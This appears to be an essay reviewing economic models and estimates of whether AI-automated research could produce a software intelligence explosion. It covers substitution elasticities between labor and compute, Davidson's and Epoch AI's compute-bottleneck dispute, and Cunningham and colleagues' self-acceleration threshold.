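AI systems that do research need chips to run on, in addition to the chips their experiments use to train networks. If better algorithms let each system run on half as many chips, a laboratory can run twice as many systems on the hardware it already has. These systems then find still better algorithms, and progress may keep accelerating without new hardware. People who study this possibility call it a software intelligence explosion.

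Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this would happen. In their model, algorithms of quality A improve at the speed

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where F is the research effort given by the formula for Y, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and a low value means that ideas get harder to find.

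In Whitfill and Wu's model, the possibility of explosive growth depends largely on whether the elasticity σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible on the existing evidence. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and explosive growth requires φ > 1. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce explosive growth without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

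### An estimate from published image models

The earliest of these estimates comes from image recognition, the field where Google tested its searches. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected 151 models from 2012 to 2021 and used 136 of them in their main calculation. They measured how much each model improved on the baselines of its day and related that improvement to the computation used to train the model and the human capital of its authors.

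Nobody had recorded the authors' working hours, so the researchers trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' records. The network had to reduce all the information it used about a paper's authors to one number, which the researchers took as the team's human capital.

In one version of the calculation, 1 percent more computation was associated with 0.145 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human capital with 0.278 percent faster progress. On those figures, a well-run laboratory would spend 34 percent of its budget on computation (0.145 / (0.145 + 0.278)). Other versions gave shares of 29 to 44 percent. Capital equipment and software made up only about 6 percent of research spending in science and engineering at American universities in 2020.

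These figures assume an elasticity of 1. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the same data, and their estimates clustered tightly around 1, with slightly higher values for the tasks with the most data. They used an approximation that works best when the elasticity is close to 1, so this is a weak test of whether it is far from 1.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that, at an elasticity of 1, Dean's hundredfold increase in computation would keep progress constant if human capital fell to 100^(−0.145/0.278), or 9 percent, of its former level. That would be a large saving, but some experts would still be needed. The human capital score has no natural unit, so 9 percent of the score doesn't mean 9 percent of the researchers or of their hours.

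Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the computation in each model's final training run, which is a particular problem for architecture search. AmoebaNet's search used about 250 times as much computation as the final CIFAR-10 training run, and their method would omit the search entirely. They point out that omitting a constant fraction would do no harm, but the fraction varies widely if some networks come from a search of 20,000 candidates and others from a few dozen trials. They expect such differences to make computation look less important than it is.

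### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database and the price of computation from GPU rental rates. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and similar sources.

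The method for estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computation, assumes that companies keep costs down. As computation gets cheaper relative to labor, a company will use more of it per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If labor becomes twice as expensive relative to computation, computation per employee should grow by a factor of 2^σ.

The basic formula gave σ = 2.58, which makes computation and labor strong substitutes. The second version replaces computation with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and these experiments take more computation as the models grow. This gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labor are perfect complements.

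| Sample or method | σ with computation | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computation prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. That description fits the second column but overstates the similarity in the first, where changing how they calculated prices moved the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. The new estimate is below the dividing line of 1, though not clearly distinguishable from it.

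The second column has a deeper problem. The researchers had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is research computation divided by training computation, multiplied by a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. Under their assumption, this number never changes for any company, even though it is the input whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has varied.

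The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computation on experiments in 2024 and 10 percent on final training runs, which makes the ratio of experiments to training 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3. The two sources may define training differently, but a 27-fold disagreement about one company in one year makes it hard to trust the same ratio for four companies over a decade. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

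### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Without a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and computation in AI research, some people have borrowed one from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI, pointed to a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. They argued that if labor and computation were equally hard to substitute for each other, a software intelligence explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

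Tom Davidson quotes and answers their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He couldn't tell where the tenfold limit came from, but he calculated that an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 puts the ceiling at 6 times today's pace. He had heard that economists' estimates of the substitution parameter r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to σ from about 0.45 to 0.87 and ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace.

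He first objects that the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by only a factor of two in these studies. This is a serious weakness because different elasticities predict similar output over that range. In the formula with a = 0.5, doubling labor raises output by 33 percent at σ = 0.5, by 41 percent at 1 and by 46 percent at 2. Researchers would have to distinguish these results in noisy data before they could choose between a 2-fold and a 30-fold gain from 100 times the labor. But this uncertainty doesn't favor a high elasticity over a low one.

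As an easy remedy, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress their companies would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both. By the same arithmetic, the managers' guesses would be useful only if they were accurate to within a few percentage points.

Davidson's second objection is that production adapts over time. A factory with too many workers for its machines gains little from the extra workers at first, but its managers may eventually find ways of working that need fewer machines. The economist Chad Jones has suggested this as a reason labor and capital look like complements in the short run but have an elasticity of substitution close to 1 in the long run. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. That is speculative, because testing a new way of doing research may take many experiments.

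Third, Davidson argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that researchers can run more of them on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. A skeptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. He replies that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments has fallen, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computation.

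This is his best historical evidence, but the research workforce was growing over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories have recently doubled or tripled each year. The added people may have made up for the missing experiments. That would be the kind of substitution Davidson needs, but we still wouldn't know whether it would continue with a thousand times the labor.

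His remaining arguments depend more on judgment. Studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median guess was 6 times. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant labor could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, make do with smaller ones and optimize every part of the software. He concludes that r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1.

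The difference between the two ends of this range is small when AI provides 10 times as much labor as people do, with output rising 2.8-fold or 3.2-fold. At 1,000 times the labor, output rises about 10-fold at one end and 32-fold at the other. Forecasters can't ignore that difference, because it determines whether ten years of progress will fit into one year or into four months. Forethought's note, however, describes the difference as small in the early stages of an explosion, when AI provides 10 to 1,000 times as much labor as people do.

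Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training computation (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, take an approach that avoids having to know the whole formula. Two of them work at METR and explain in METR (2026) that they want to forecast AI capabilities in order to assess the risks. The team asks whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of people and chips stayed the same. In their model it does if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

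1. the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort,
2. the gain in research effort when AI becomes more capable,
3. the gain in capability when algorithms become more efficient.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For the first quantity, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the third, the score rises among past models by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training computation, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

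For comparison, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when coding agents were new and had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. To reach 15 percent per point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating itself in this sense, though the gain per point has probably been growing.

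They call this calculation rough, and its result depends heavily on the first quantity. The table shows the results for other estimates they list of how much algorithms improve each year, still assuming that research inputs triple.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 42 percent |
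| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | Initial training (the figure they use) | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent per point would already be enough. This is less alarming than it sounds because Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and because research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

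Another way to estimate the second quantity gives a lower figure. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a laboratory that spends its budget efficiently, this quantity equals the share of research spending on running AI labor multiplied by the value of one more point, measured in additional AI researchers. From a 2023 study, they infer that a point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. At 30 percent, AI labor would have to account for half of all research spending to reach the threshold, while at 15 percent the quantity would fall just short even if the whole budget went to AI labor.

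They found no data on that share, but an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) gives some indication of it. The median researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. At the $300,000 to $500,000 a year that The New York Times reported in 2017, a researcher costs roughly $1,150 to $1,900 per working day, so agents would make up 24 to 34 percent of the combined cost. Their share of the whole research budget is smaller, because the budget also pays for experiments. The chart shows only the median researcher, and the 2017 salaries are probably too low for OpenAI today. Still, the estimate suggests that OpenAI had not reached the lower of the two thresholds, though it could soon do so if spending on agents keeps growing at this rate.

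The elasticity of substitution determines whether an acceleration continues. If labor and experiments are complements, each additional AI researcher adds less once experiments become scarce. The second quantity then falls, and the acceleration can stop.

### Forecasts built on these assumptions

Whitfill and Wu mention one of the boldest forecasts, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), which projected that AI would reach superintelligence through self-improvement by 2027. Such a forecast can come true only if a shortage of computation does not slow research much before then.

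In a 2025 model of how fast and how far a software intelligence explosion would go, Davidson and Houlden estimate four main parameters: the initial speedup from automation, the returns to research, the distance to the physical limits of software, and the losses when many researchers work in parallel. The elasticity of substitution between labor and experimental computation isn't one of them.

More recent work has not closed this gap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether computation would be a bottleneck. It cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, whereas Cunningham and colleagues assume 1. If both figures measure the same thing, the required gain per point falls from 15 percent to between 8 and 13 percent. The review concludes that productivity gains have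 not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models research as many tasks that are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. The elasticity here is between tasks, so the tasks that only people can do limit the whole. This limit weakens as more capable AI reduces the number of these tasks. The model describes when AI labor can replace human labor and explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in computation for experiments. It therefore helps with Dean's original question about the expert but not with the dispute between Davidson and Epoch AI.

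In an August 2025 study by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that effective computation would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

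These numbers refer to different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues stress that fully automating research need not accelerate progress. An AI could build its successor without human help and still have to wait for experiments, or ideas could get harder to find as fast as the AI got better at looking for them.

### What architecture search can tell these models

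The missing elasticity can't be estimated from the early searches because the labor that went into them wasn't recorded. GPU-days per researcher-year fell steeply between Zoph and Le's search and DARTS, but better search methods caused that fall. Those methods change the formula itself, so the fall doesn't show how labor and computation trade off within it.

Architecture search is more informative about Davidson's claim that researchers can get more experiments from the same chips. If AI researchers could reduce the computation needed for experiments across the field as sharply as DARTS reduced it for a search, a fixed supply of chips would limit them much less. But the networks DARTS found were only slightly better than random ones, so running thousands of times as many searches doesn't bring thousands of times as much progress.

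Neural architecture search also provides evidence on how well small experiments predict large ones, which Whitfill and Wu represent with a single constant. Small experiments worked well for choosing NASNet's cells, but they poorly predicted the best depth and width of a ResNet and whether HybridNorm would work in a larger language model. The constant evidently depends on the design question, and researchers can't know it for a new kind of network until they test a large one.

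For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work on architectures less than work whose results take little computation to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They also show that speeding up only part of a process limits the overall gain. Suppose two parts of a process each use half of the computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computation falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, so the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Multiplying labor by 100 at an elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result.

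Measuring the elasticity properly would take an experiment that varies both inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labor and computation, or save money by using AI agents in place of people. Architecture search would suit the cheaper version, because a program can score the results. Researchers could have groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents improve the same network, trying each group size with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours, and then fit the formula to the nine results. Each input would vary a hundredfold, far more than in the studies of factories. The experiment would still measure substitution only at a small scale and only for labor that AI supplies.
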